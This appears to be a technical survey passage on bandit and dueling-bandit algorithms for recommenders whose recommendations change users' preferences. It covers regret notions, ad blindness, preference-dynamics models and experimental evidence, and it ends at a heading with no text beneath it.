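# Bandit learning when recommendations change the user's preferences

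## What bandit and dueling-bandit guarantees assume about preferences

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice with limited feedback. In each round, an algorithm picks one option from a fixed set and gets feedback only on how well that option does. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of these machines has to play them to find out which one pays best. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where a doctor must decide which treatment the next patient gets. Online services now use the same model to pick advertisements, headlines and page layouts.

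Standard bandit algorithms are proven to do nearly as well as the best option, but the proofs assume that the user's preferences either stay fixed or change in ways the recommender doesn't influence. In a recommender, the options are songs, films or articles, and a click or a play shows that an item did well. Unlike a slot machine, whose odds stay the same however often it is played, a person who hears the same kind of song every day may tire of it or grow fond of it.

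### Arms, rewards and regret

Suppose a recommender has K items and shows one of them in each of T rounds. Bandit papers call the items arms and the user's response a reward, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In the basic model, which Slivkins (2019) describes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm observes only the chosen arm's reward. Each arm also has its own reward distribution, and each time the arm is shown, its reward is drawn independently from that distribution. This last assumption matters here because it fixes each arm's mean reward for the whole run.

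The recommender isn't given these means. If it only shows item 1, it collects no evidence that item 2 is better, so it has to explore, and each round of exploration may lose a click that it could have gotten by exploiting its current estimates. Regret, the total loss, is T times the mean reward of the best arm, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms it showed. If users click the best item half the time and another item 40% of the time, the gap between them is 0.1, and showing the weaker item 300 times adds 30 to regret. An algorithm has sublinear regret if this total grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero.

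Even a crude method achieves that. The recommender can try every item a set number of times and then stick with whichever has the best average. Slivkins shows that a well-chosen trial period gives regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring the dependence on K and a logarithmic factor. The weakness is that the recommender ignores the results during the trial period, so an item that looks hopeless after ten showings is still shown as often as the rest.

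### UCB and EXP3

The UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm follows a principle called optimism under uncertainty. For each item, it adds a bonus of √(2 log T / n) to the average reward so far, where n is the number of times it has shown the item. It then shows the item with the highest total. A high total means either that the item has done well or that the recommender has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to show it. With high probability, every average lies within its bonus of the true mean. In that case, UCB can pick an item with gap Δ only while Δ is at most twice the item's bonus, so it shows the item at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. Each showing adds Δ to regret, so the item contributes at most about 8 log T / Δ. Total regret therefore grows like log T when the gaps are fixed. This bound is useless when gaps may be arbitrarily small, but regret still stays below order √(KT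 log T), and no algorithm can beat order √(KT) on every instance.

EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) does not assume that an arm has a mean reward. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round, possibly out of malice. The literature calls whoever or whatever sets the rewards the adversary. If an algorithm is predictable, the adversary can make each of its choices a bad one and force regret of at least T/2. To avoid this, EXP3 draws its arm at random, from probabilities that start out equal. It then divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it picked that arm. For example, a loss of 1 on an arm that had a one-in-ten chance counts as 10, because the algorithm observes that arm's loss in only one round out of ten on average. Arms it did not pick count as 0, and the resulting estimates are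 correct on average for every arm. The algorithm sets the next probabilities in proportion to exp(−η × estimated total loss), where η is a step size. With η tuned to the horizon, the bound on regret is √(2TK ln K).

UCB's logarithmic regret bound means that the recommender makes few mistakes once it has identified the best item, provided that there is such an item and it stays best. EXP3's bound means that, for any sequence of rewards, the recommender's total reward will not fall far short of that of the best single item in hindsight. If every item is poor for half the run, that best single item also earns little during that half.

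The bounds in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also show how long a logarithm can take to pay off. Take ten items, one of them better than the other nine by 0.1, and set UCB's tuning parameter to 3. After a million rounds the UCB bound is about 7,500 and the EXP3 bound about 6,800. After a hundred million they are about 10,000 and 68,000. (Both are upper bounds and say little about typical performance.)

### Learning from comparisons

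Often a user can't put a number on an item but can say which of two is better. Dueling bandits are bandit problems with this kind of feedback. In each round the recommender shows the user two items (arms) and learns only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the user by a preference matrix, a K-by-K table whose entry for items i and j is the probability that i beats j. The entries for (i, j) and (j, i) add up to 1. Comparisons are noisy, so with an entry of 0.6 the better item still loses four duels in ten on average. The closer an entry is to one half, the more duels it takes to tell which item is better.

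In an ordinary bandit, the best arm is the one with the highest mean. The best arm is less obvious from a preference matrix, so the usual choice is the Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) defines the regret of a round as the average margin by which the Condorcet winner would beat the two arms in the duel. This regret is zero only when the winner duels itself, and a dueling algorithm commits to an arm by choosing it for both sides of the duel. The paper's algorithm extends UCB to pairs of arms. It keeps an optimistic estimate for every entry of the matrix, picks a candidate that might still beat all other arms, and duels it against the arm with the best optimistic chance of beating it. If a Condorcet winner exists, regret grows like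 log T.

It may not exist. Suppose one viewer's choices among three films follow this matrix, where each entry is the probability that the viewer chooses the row's film over the column's.

| | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Comedy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Documentary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The thriller beats the comedy, the comedy beats the documentary, and the documentary beats the thriller. Every film loses to some other film, so there is no Condorcet winner. The films can still be ranked by their Borda scores, shown in the last column. An arm's Borda score is the probability that it beats an opponent picked uniformly at random from the other arms. The thriller's score is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65, the highest of the three, so it is the Borda winner. Every preference matrix has at least one Borda winner.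 Cycles and near-ties also occur in real data. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) reports a large Microsoft data set on web search that has no Condorcet winner.

Even when a Condorcet winner and a Borda winner both exist, they can be different arms, and researchers disagree about which to prefer. Zoghi and colleagues argue for the Condorcet winner because users pick it when they see the two side by side. Jamieson and colleagues answer with an example about T-shirt designs. One design beats every other with probability 0.51. A second design beats the first with probability 0.49 and always beats the rest. With ten designs, their Borda scores are 0.51 and about 0.94. The second design seems the better choice for a recommender that will show it against many different alternatives, and small errors in the estimated preference matrix are less likely to change its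 status as the winner.

The recommender can in principle look for the Borda winner as in an ordinary bandit, by dueling an arm against a random opponent and treating a win as a reward, but this adds regret when the opponents are bad items. In the film example, the thriller ranks first because of its 0.9 win probability against the comedy, so the recommender has to keep showing the comedy, its worst film, to learn that the thriller is best. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) prove in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* that this extra regret is unavoidable when the preference matrix may change from round to round. The best possible Borda regret is then of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms, compared with √(KT) for ordinary adversarial bandits. Over a million rounds, leaving out K, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000.

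The better rates are achievable for Condorcet regret. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives a single algorithm whose regret is of order log T when the preference matrix is fixed and √(KT) when it changes, without knowing which case it faces. The algorithm also works when the recommender shows more than two items and sees only which one won. However, it assumes that the same arm remains unbeaten in every round, even when the matrix changes. Saha and colleagues had already objected that this assumption makes little sense in a changing environment, because it rules out a change in which arm is best, the change that would matter most.

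### Where fixed preferences enter the proofs

The proof for UCB uses the assumption that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution to bound the gap between the arm's average observed reward and its mean. Slivkins describes a tape for each arm, filled with these draws before the first round. The recommender reads the j-th cell the j-th time it shows the arm. The order in which it reads the tapes doesn't change their contents, so the average of the first j cells approaches the arm's mean as j grows. If repeated plays wear a song out, the fortieth cell comes from a different distribution than the first, and there is no single mean for the average to approach. The bonus that UCB adds to the average still shrinks, because its formula contains only the number of showings. UCB's confidence interval therefore narrows around an average that may not match the song's expected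 reward in any round.

EXP3 does not require an arm's rewards to have the same mean in every round. Its guarantee has a clear meaning when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that the rewards in each round do not depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. An adaptive adversary reacts to those choices, but it need not be hostile. Slivkins's examples include a news site whose bandit algorithm changes what its readers like to read. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a regret bound of order √(TK ln K) for a variant of EXP3 even against an adaptive adversary, but the benchmark is then less meaningful. Regret compares the algorithm's reward with what arm i would have earned in each round of the history that the recommender produced, although always showing arm i would have produced a different history with different rewards. Slivkins gives a case where arm 2 looks much better as long as the algorithm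 plays arm 1, while arm 1 might have looked better had the algorithm always played arm 2. Low regret against the best arm on the observed history can therefore accompany a poor outcome. The usual remedy is policy regret, which evaluates a competing sequence of actions on the history that sequence would have produced.

Dueling-bandit guarantees rely on both versions of the assumption. In the stationary setting, Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume that the outcome of a duel has the same probability "regardless of the outcomes in previous iterations". In the adversarial setting of Saha and colleagues, the environment fixes all T preference matrices before the first round. Their proof moves the choice of the best arm outside an average over the algorithm's random choices, which is valid only because the identity of that arm does not depend on the algorithm. Akash and colleagues keep the same condition.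 Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, distinguish their model from earlier dueling-bandit work on the grounds that the earlier work assumes preferences do not respond to the history of items.

### Fixed preferences, exogenous drift and adaptive preferences

In bandit papers, "learner", "player" and "forecaster" all refer to the algorithm, not to the user whose preferences shift. "Agent" can mean either one, since Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it for the algorithm and Agarwal and Brown use it for the user.

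In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) distinguish the kinds of change by writing an item's mean reward as a function of the current round, t, and the number of times, n, that the recommender has already shown the item.

- With **fixed preferences** the mean depends on neither. Slivkins's news site is an example: each round brings a new visitor from the same population, so a headline always has the same chance of a click. Nobody stays long enough for the site to change them.
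- With **exogenous drift** the mean depends on t alone. An article goes out of date whether or not the site shows it.
- With **adaptive preferences** the mean depends on what the recommender has done. Seznec and colleagues mention the listener who gets bored when songs of one genre come up over and over.

A bandit recommender can follow changing preferences fairly well if the changes are limited and have causes other than its recommendations. If the total change over T rounds stays within a budget V, the best achievable regret with K items is of order (VK)^(1/3)T^(2/3). This regret is measured against choosing the best item in every round, a much harder benchmark than the best fixed item.

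The data may not show which kind of change is happening. If a site shows the same article in every round, t and n rise together, and a falling click rate could be due to staleness or boredom. Pausing the article may help if the reader is bored, but it won't help if the news is old.

Seznec and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when some items lose value with time and others lose value with use. Their noise-free construction has one item of each kind. It may be better to show the item that can decay with time first, even if it is currently worth less, because the other keeps its value until it is shown. Whether it is better depends on how soon the other item loses value once it is shown, which the recommender can't know beforehand. For every strategy, there is a version of the problem in which regret against the best plan is at least about T/8 over T rounds.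 When only one kind of decay is present, a single algorithm of theirs is near-optimal without needing to be set for one or the other. This result assumes that values never rise, so it does not cover a listener who recovers from boredom after a break.

The guarantee also assumes that each item affects only its own appeal. But a month of thrillers may change how much a user likes documentaries. In Agarwal and Brown's model, the appeal of every item can depend on the user's full history of choices.

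## How past recommendations change later choices

Some of the clearest evidence that a recommender can change how its users respond comes from advertising. People who have seen many poor ads beside Google's search results become less willing to click on any ad. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this ads blindness. Ads sightedness is the opposite effect, in which people become more willing to click after seeing good ads.

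### How Google measured ad blindness

An ordinary A/B test gives one group of users the existing system, A, and another group a changed system, B. If B shows more ads, the groups' clicks differ from the first day because the pages differ. The slow change in the users themselves is often much smaller, and a holiday season or an unrelated software update can hide it. The team found it practically impossible to correct for such disturbances by modeling them, so they changed the experiment. After about three months on A and B, both groups got the same system. Because the pages are the same during this "post-period", any remaining difference in clicks comes from what the groups saw earlier.

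However, this method gives a result only at the end. To follow the change as it happened, the team also drew a new set of users each day from a large pool that normally got A, and gave them B for that day only. These users got the same system that day as the long-term B group, but their earlier recommendations had mostly come from A.

The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Each group's willingness to click moved toward a new level, and curves of the form a(1 − exp(−bt)) fitted the movement reasonably well, with the same speed b for all ten. Here a is the eventual change and t is the time since the start. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, base a bandit model on a simple rule that produces this curve. Let q be the user's willingness to click, and let it move a fixed fraction λ of the way toward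 a target at each step:

q ← q + λ(target − q)

After t steps, q has changed by (target − starting value) × (1 − (1 − λ)^t), which is the fitted curve with b = −log(1 − λ). If λ is 5% a day, half of the change happens in about two weeks.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that users become less likely to click on ads (blindness) or more likely to (sightedness) depending on the relevance of the ads they have seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those ads linked to. Google acted on this finding by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

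A poor ad lowers the response to good ads too, and a bandit algorithm that only compares ads with each other can miss this. If a misleading ad gets the most clicks, the algorithm keeps showing it, even when clicks on all ads fall by the same proportion, because that ad still ranks first. Poor ads can also make people avoid the whole site. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* covers three natural experiments, with a combined sample of 10 million, in which people avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads on its front page.

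Google's curves are averages over many users, so they don't show how any one user changes. Everyone's willingness to click may decline gradually, but the average would follow the same curve if each user clicked as before until suddenly giving up on ads, with a 5% chance of doing so each day. For a recommender that learns from a single user, clicks would decline slowly in the first case and stop without warning in the second.

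### Familiarity, boredom and learning

Trust in the service affects all items at once, while other mechanisms change how much a user likes one item or one kind of item. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turn several findings from psychology into update rules. They describe each item by a list of numbers v, such as how much action or romance a film contains, and the user's tastes by a corresponding list π. The better the two lists match, the higher the user rates the item.

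**Familiarity.** People tend to like things more after seeing them more often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In the simplest rule, each showing moves the user's tastes a fraction γ of the way toward the item:

π ← π + γ(v − π)

Showing an item makes it more appealing to the user, which makes the recommender more likely to show it again. In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating eventually repeats one item, and the user's tastes converge on it. The simulated rule for how exposure changes tastes implies that repetition can make a user like anything, even something they dislike at first, which goes well beyond the evidence. Much of that evidence comes from meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. A more relevant experiment used pictures of made-up products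 with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the attractiveness rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

**Boredom.** Repetition can also have the opposite effect. In one of the experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. The paper models such declines as hedonic adaptation, a steady return to a personal baseline:

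π ← π + γ(baseline − π)

This drift is the same whatever the recommender shows, so the rule can't describe boredom with a particular item. The simplest rule that can gives each item a fatigue level between 0 and 1. The level moves a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 when the user gets the item and toward 0 when they don't, and the item's appeal falls as its fatigue rises. This feedback is self-correcting, because a recommender that follows clicks will switch to something else as the item's appeal falls. The song and painting experiments lasted minutes at most, so they provide little evidence about how quickly a bored user recovers over weeks.

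**Learning.** A user who has never watched a documentary can only guess whether they would like one. Suppose that their estimate m is the average of their experiences so far. After the n-th documentary, which they enjoy by an amount x, it becomes

m ← m + (x − m)/n

A film that is better than expected makes the user more likely to choose that kind of film again, and a worse one makes them less likely to. This effect weakens as the user gains experience. After one bad documentary, the user may never choose another, in which case their estimate of documentaries stays wrong.

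Behavior can change through learning while tastes stay the same. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment that changed a mail button on msn.com. Users clicked the new button at first and stopped once they learned that it had changed, so the change in clicks is not evidence of a change in their taste in email.

Curmei and colleagues also model a user whose tastes respond to good and bad surprises. Tastes move toward an item that beats the user's average past rating and away from one that falls short of it. The printed formula for surprise has the opposite sign from the text. When the recommender always shows its top pick, interest in an item grows until the user's expectations rise to match it, then falls almost to zero before the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they did not test any of their rules on data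 from a real platform.

### The same comics in two orders

Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, directly tested the bandit assumption of fixed rewards. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Forty readers got the five series in rotation, while another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. The comics within a series always came in the same order. If each series had a fixed mean reward, its average rating should have been about the same in both groups.

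Readers in the rotation group rated three of the five series higher, although the session took less than half an hour. The difference was 0.57 points for the liberal political cartoons, 0.45 for the conservative ones and 0.29 for the family comics. The differences for the other two series, 0.13 for gag comics and 0.05 for office comics, could easily be chance.

An average difference can be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. People who read comics every day rated the office comics 0.65 points lower in rotation than in blocks, while less frequent readers rated them 0.55 points higher. In all five series, daily readers preferred blocks and less frequent readers preferred rotation.

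These subgroups have only 16 to 23 readers each. If one happened to contain more generous raters, all five series would differ in the same direction, which is the pattern Leqi and colleagues found. In the block order, each series also appears in a single stretch of the session, so readers tiring of the task itself would rate the later series lower. The experiment is good evidence that mean ratings were not fixed, but weaker evidence that repetition changed them. Leqi and colleagues call dependence on past showings one possibility among many.

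### Altered feeds and political attitudes

Much of the public worry about recommenders concerns political views, on which experiments have found smaller effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looks like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. The lists were either slanted, with three of the four videos taking the same side as the one just watched, or balanced, with two.

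Compared with the balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But someone picking at random from the lists would also have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in what was offered is enough to explain the change in viewing, without any change in taste.

Liu and colleagues measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the effects of the slanted lists were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so a much larger average effect would probably have shown up. In the fourth experiment, participants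 watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on attitudes than sequences that didn't.

Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not draw on each person's viewing history. Liu and colleagues therefore do not rule out effects from years of use, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their null result also concerns opinions about policy, whereas a bandit's preference model describes what a user will choose. Someone may come to like angry videos about the minimum wage without changing their mind about it. To measure that change, the experiment would have had to offer both groups the same list of videos at the end.

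The kind of content people see may affect polarization more than its political leaning. An experiment on the social network X during the 2024 US election targeted posts expressing animosity. In a comment published by Science Media Centre España, an expert said that such interventions have a measurable effect on polarization, while simply adjusting ideological exposure often does little. The expert warned against generalizing the size of the effect, because the experiment was short and took place at the most heated point of the campaign.

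### Why click logs may not reveal the cause

Suppose that over a year, thrillers rise from 40% to 70% of what a platform's users watch. At least four explanations could account for this rise, and they differ in what they imply users would choose if the platform now offered a wide selection.

| Explanation | What changed | Choices from a wide menu |
|---|---|---|
| Changed taste | The users | More thrillers than a year ago |
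| Better matching | The recommender's estimate of their tastes | Mostly thrillers, as a year ago |
| Limited exposure | The films on offer | The same mix as a year ago |
| Changed pool of users | Who is still on the platform | For each remaining user, the same as a year ago |

The last explanation, that some users leave, requires no change in anyone's behavior. If half of the users watch thrillers 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is 40%, and it rises to 70% when the second half leaves. Exposure can also narrow through a loop in which clicks shape the ranking and the ranking shapes the next clicks. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studies such a loop with simulations and with hundreds of participants, whose activity updated the rankings as they used them. In such a loop, clicks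 can become more extreme without the users becoming more extreme, because the ranking also affects what they click.

Even a complete record of menus and choices may not be enough to tell whether past choices changed users' tastes. Suppose that every user chooses between a thriller and a documentary each evening. If tastes reinforce themselves, a user might choose the thriller with probability (1 + thrillers watched) / (2 + films watched), which is an urn model. The probability is 1/2 on the first evening and 2/3 after one thriller. Now suppose instead that tastes never change but differ between users. Each user has a fixed probability of choosing the thriller, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who chose the thriller on the first evening is more likely to be a thriller fan, and the probability that they choose it again is also 2/3. Every longer sequence of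 choices also has the same probability under both accounts, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. For example, two thrillers followed by a documentary have probability 1/12 in both.

An experiment can show whether tastes reinforce themselves or are fixed. The experimenter has a random half of the users watch a thriller on the first evening, whatever they would have chosen. If tastes reinforce themselves, two thirds of this group will choose the thriller on the second evening. If tastes are fixed, only half will, because a randomly chosen group contains no more thriller fans than any other.

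### Experiments that separate the causes

Google's post-period likewise randomizes people's history and then compares their behavior under identical conditions. With a personalized recommender, however, two groups using the same software still get different recommendations, because the software has learned from different clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) documents this problem in a large field experiment. A temporary campaign on a platform changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from their behavior, and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. Without evidence on how the feeds had changed, this could have looked like lasting persuasion. To isolate a change in taste, an experiment has to show both groups the same options or erase what the recommender has learned about them.

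*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of other titles. The experiment measures how exposure affects choice while the exposure lasts. To find out whether tastes also changed, Netflix would have to show every group the same titles afterward and compare their choices.

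*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment in which the algorithm chose posts for treated users with random preference weights instead of their own, so their feeds could not narrow through better matching to their tastes. Because the random weights did not resemble real users' tastes, the treated group also saw posts that were less popular. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect popularity as well as matching.

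An experiment has to account for the people who leave before it can rule out a changed pool of users as the explanation for its results. Google identified its users by cookies, which are small files stored in the browser. Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether their results might only reflect a bias among long-lived cookies. They thought this unlikely, partly because the quality of the ads predicted the effects so well. But the Yahoo results suggest that bad ads keep people away from a site, so departures may depend on ad quality too.

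Detecting slow changes in preferences takes long experiments. Some platforms keep a holdout group, a set of users who get none of the changes being tested. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* uses Facebook's holdout group as a nine-year experiment on advertising. A similar group that received randomly chosen recommendations could show whether years of personalization change people's tastes.

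### How the models' assumptions compare with the evidence

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) represents the user's history as a memory vector, which records each item's share of their past choices. A preference model uses this vector to score every item, and the user picks from a menu with probabilities proportional to the scores. The comics and ad experiments support the general idea that responses depend on history, but they give less support to this particular form of memory.

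The memory vector counts only items that the user chose. But people in the mere-exposure experiments came to prefer things they had only seen, and Google's users reacted to ads they had viewed as well as ads they had clicked. A film that a user passes over every evening may therefore affect later choices, even though the memory vector does not count it.

The memory vector also does not record the order of past recommendations. The comics experiment allows a test of whether order matters, because both groups rated the same fiftieth comic after reading the same 49 others. If only the shares matter, the two groups should rate that comic equally. A difference would suggest that recent items count for more, as in Agarwal and Brown's later model of fading memory. But with about 40 readers in each group, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance variation.

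The preference model itself may differ between users, which fits the opposite reactions of daily and occasional comics readers, so a recommender can't safely assume that what bores one user will bore another.

Ad blindness does not fit the menu model. If a user loses trust in the service and every score falls by half, the choice probabilities stay the same, because only the ratios between scores matter. The user must also pick something from every menu. To represent someone who stops clicking or leaves the site, the model would need an option to choose nothing, with a score that does not fall with the others.

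## What regret measures when the user reacts to the recommender

External regret compares a recommender with other items on the history the recommender actually produced, while policy regret compares it with those items on the history they would have produced. If the user reacts to recommendations, a recommender can have no regret by one measure and high regret by the other.

### Two comparisons, round by round

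In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe the user's response in round t by a loss f_t(x_1, …, x_t) between 0 and 1, where x_1 to x_t are the items shown so far. The loss is 0 if the user clicks and 1 otherwise. The adversary fixes all these functions before the first round, but the user can still react to the recommendations because each function includes a response to every possible history.

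Let X_1, X_2, … be the items that the recommender shows, and compare it with always showing some single item y:

External regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

Policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Both sums run from round 1 to round T, and y is whichever item makes the regret largest. The first term is the same in both lines, but the subtracted terms differ from the second round on.

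| Round | Actual loss | Subtracted in external regret | Subtracted in policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f_1(X_1) | f_1(y) | f_1(y) |
| 2 | f_2(X_1, X_2) | f_2(X_1, y) | f_2(y, y) |
| 3 | f_3(X_1, X_2, X_3) | f_3(X_1, X_2, y) | f_3(y, y, y) |

If the adversary is oblivious, only the last item in each bracket matters and the two columns agree. Otherwise, the external column adds up T separate one-round departures from the same history, and in general no way of choosing items could have produced that total. Each entry on its own describes something that could have happened. In round 3, for example, the recommender could have shown y after X_1 and X_2. But the second item is y in the entry for round 2 and X_2 in the entry for round 3.

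Suppose a user needs time to get into documentaries. A documentary has a loss of 0 if the previous item was also a documentary and 1 otherwise, while a thriller always has a loss of 0.5. A recommender that shows only thrillers has a total loss of T/2 over T rounds. External regret is zero because it keeps this history fixed, and a documentary shown after a thriller would have had a loss of 1 in every round. But showing documentaries from the start would have had a total loss of 1, so policy regret is T/2 − 1.

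### Making every competitor look bad

A recommender can have low external regret because it loses little or because every alternative would have lost just as much. Arora and colleagues illustrate the second case with an algorithm that looks for an action after which the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. It then repeats that action forever. On this history, the algorithm's loss grows as fast as that of every alternative, so its external regret stops growing.

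In a recommender, the action could be an intrusive ad that makes people ignore whatever comes next. A site that shows the ad in every round gets almost no clicks, yet its external regret is at most 1, because its users would have ignored any other item too. A site whose users click on everything has about the same external regret. EXP3 isn't designed to make users ignore its recommendations, since it moves toward items with low observed losses, but external regret would not reveal it if that happened.

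### A first recommendation that puts the user off for good

Policy regret closes this loophole, but no algorithm can keep it sublinear for every possible user. The proof by Arora and colleagues needs only the first round. Take any recommender, and let y be an item that it shows first with some probability p above zero. Now consider a user with these losses:

- In round 1 the loss is 0, whatever the recommender shows.
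- In every later round the loss is 1 if the first item was y, and 0 if it was not.

With probability p the recommender starts with y and loses T − 1, so its expected loss is p(T − 1). Always showing any other item would have lost nothing, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which is linear in T. External regret is zero because after the first round all items have the same loss on any given history.

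A user might never click again if the first recommendation after signing up is off-putting. With K items, any recommender has at least a 1/K probability of showing some particular item first. A user who is put off by that item therefore causes expected policy regret of at least (T − 1)/K over T rounds. If ten items are equally likely to come first and there are a thousand rounds, the recommender loses about 100 clicks on average, because it has a one-in-ten chance of losing 999 and otherwise loses none.

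The recommender loses clicks here even though its external regret is zero, and policy regret counts that loss. It's fair to object that policy regret is too strict a standard, because the recommender learns which item to avoid only after it is too late, whereas the benchmark avoids it from the start.

The damage can also build up gradually. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies EXP3's calculations and gives each arm a loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will pick it in that round. EXP3 ends up picking all K arms about equally often and loses about 1/K per round. Always playing one arm would have driven that arm's loss toward zero, because the copied calculation would have kept lowering the probability of picking it.

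### Why UCB and EXP3 fail for different reasons

UCB's assumption of fixed mean rewards is false for the user who needs time to get into documentaries, so its theorem doesn't apply and even its external regret may be large. (When preferences reinforce themselves, its regret can be linear, as the next section explains.)

EXP3 needs no such assumption, and variants of it keep external regret at order √T even for users who react. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) warn in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that this result is easy to misunderstand. It concerns a different kind of regret from the linear lower bound, so the two results are consistent. With the user who is put off for good, EXP3 can lose every click after the first and still meet its guarantee.

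A better model of how rewards change could correct UCB's false assumption. EXP3's regret bound already holds, so there we must first change the benchmark used to measure regret, then find an algorithm that performs well against the new benchmark.

### Holding an item for a batch of rounds

Such an algorithm exists if the user's memory is limited. An adversary has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current item and the m items before it. The user who needs time to get into documentaries has memory 1.

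Arora and colleagues show how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret against such adversaries. They divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each batch the original algorithm picks an arm. The recommender shows this arm τ times in a row and then gives the original algorithm a single number, the average loss over the batch. The original algorithm therefore runs for only about T/τ rounds. If its external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

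τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original algorithm's external regret over the batches, multiplied by τ because one unit of average loss is τ units of actual loss.

The second term bounds the difference between external regret and policy regret. External regret compares the recommender with one that switches to y at the start of the batch, while policy regret compares it with one that has shown y all along. After y has been shown for m rounds, the user remembers only y in either case, so the losses are identical. The losses can differ only in the first m rounds of each batch, by at most 1 per round, and there are at most T/τ batches, so the total difference is at most mT/τ.

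The last term covers the rounds left over when τ does not divide T.

If the original algorithm has a square-root rate, R(J) = C√J, the first term becomes C√(Tτ), which grows with τ while the second term shrinks. Setting τ = T^(1/3)/C^(2/3) makes the first term C^(2/3)T^(2/3) and the second m times as large. Policy regret is then at most about (m + 1)C^(2/3)T^(2/3), so it has a T^(2/3) rate, compared with √T for the original algorithm's external regret.

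For EXP3 against adaptive adversaries, Arora and colleagues use C = √(7K ln K), where K is the number of items. With ten items and a million rounds, each batch lasts about 18 rounds. The regret bound is about 109,000 if the adversary has a memory of one round and about 600,000 if it has a memory of ten.

A designer who knows m can do better by leaving the first m losses of each batch out of the average. The averages then no longer depend on earlier batches, so EXP3's smaller constant for oblivious adversaries, C = √(2K ln K), applies. Longer batches also become worthwhile, and the factor m + 1 falls to 2m^(1/3). In the example with a memory of ten, batches of about 130 rounds lower the bound to about 155,000.

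The benchmark is still a single item shown forever, which is a poor standard for a listener who tires of repetition. Arora and colleagues extend their result to competing sequences with up to s switches, which multiplies the leading term by about s^(1/3). But a listener who wants a different song every few rounds needs s proportional to T, which makes s^(1/3)T^(2/3) linear in T again. A later section covers regret against the best sequence for users who tire and recover.

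### Why long memories defeat the repair

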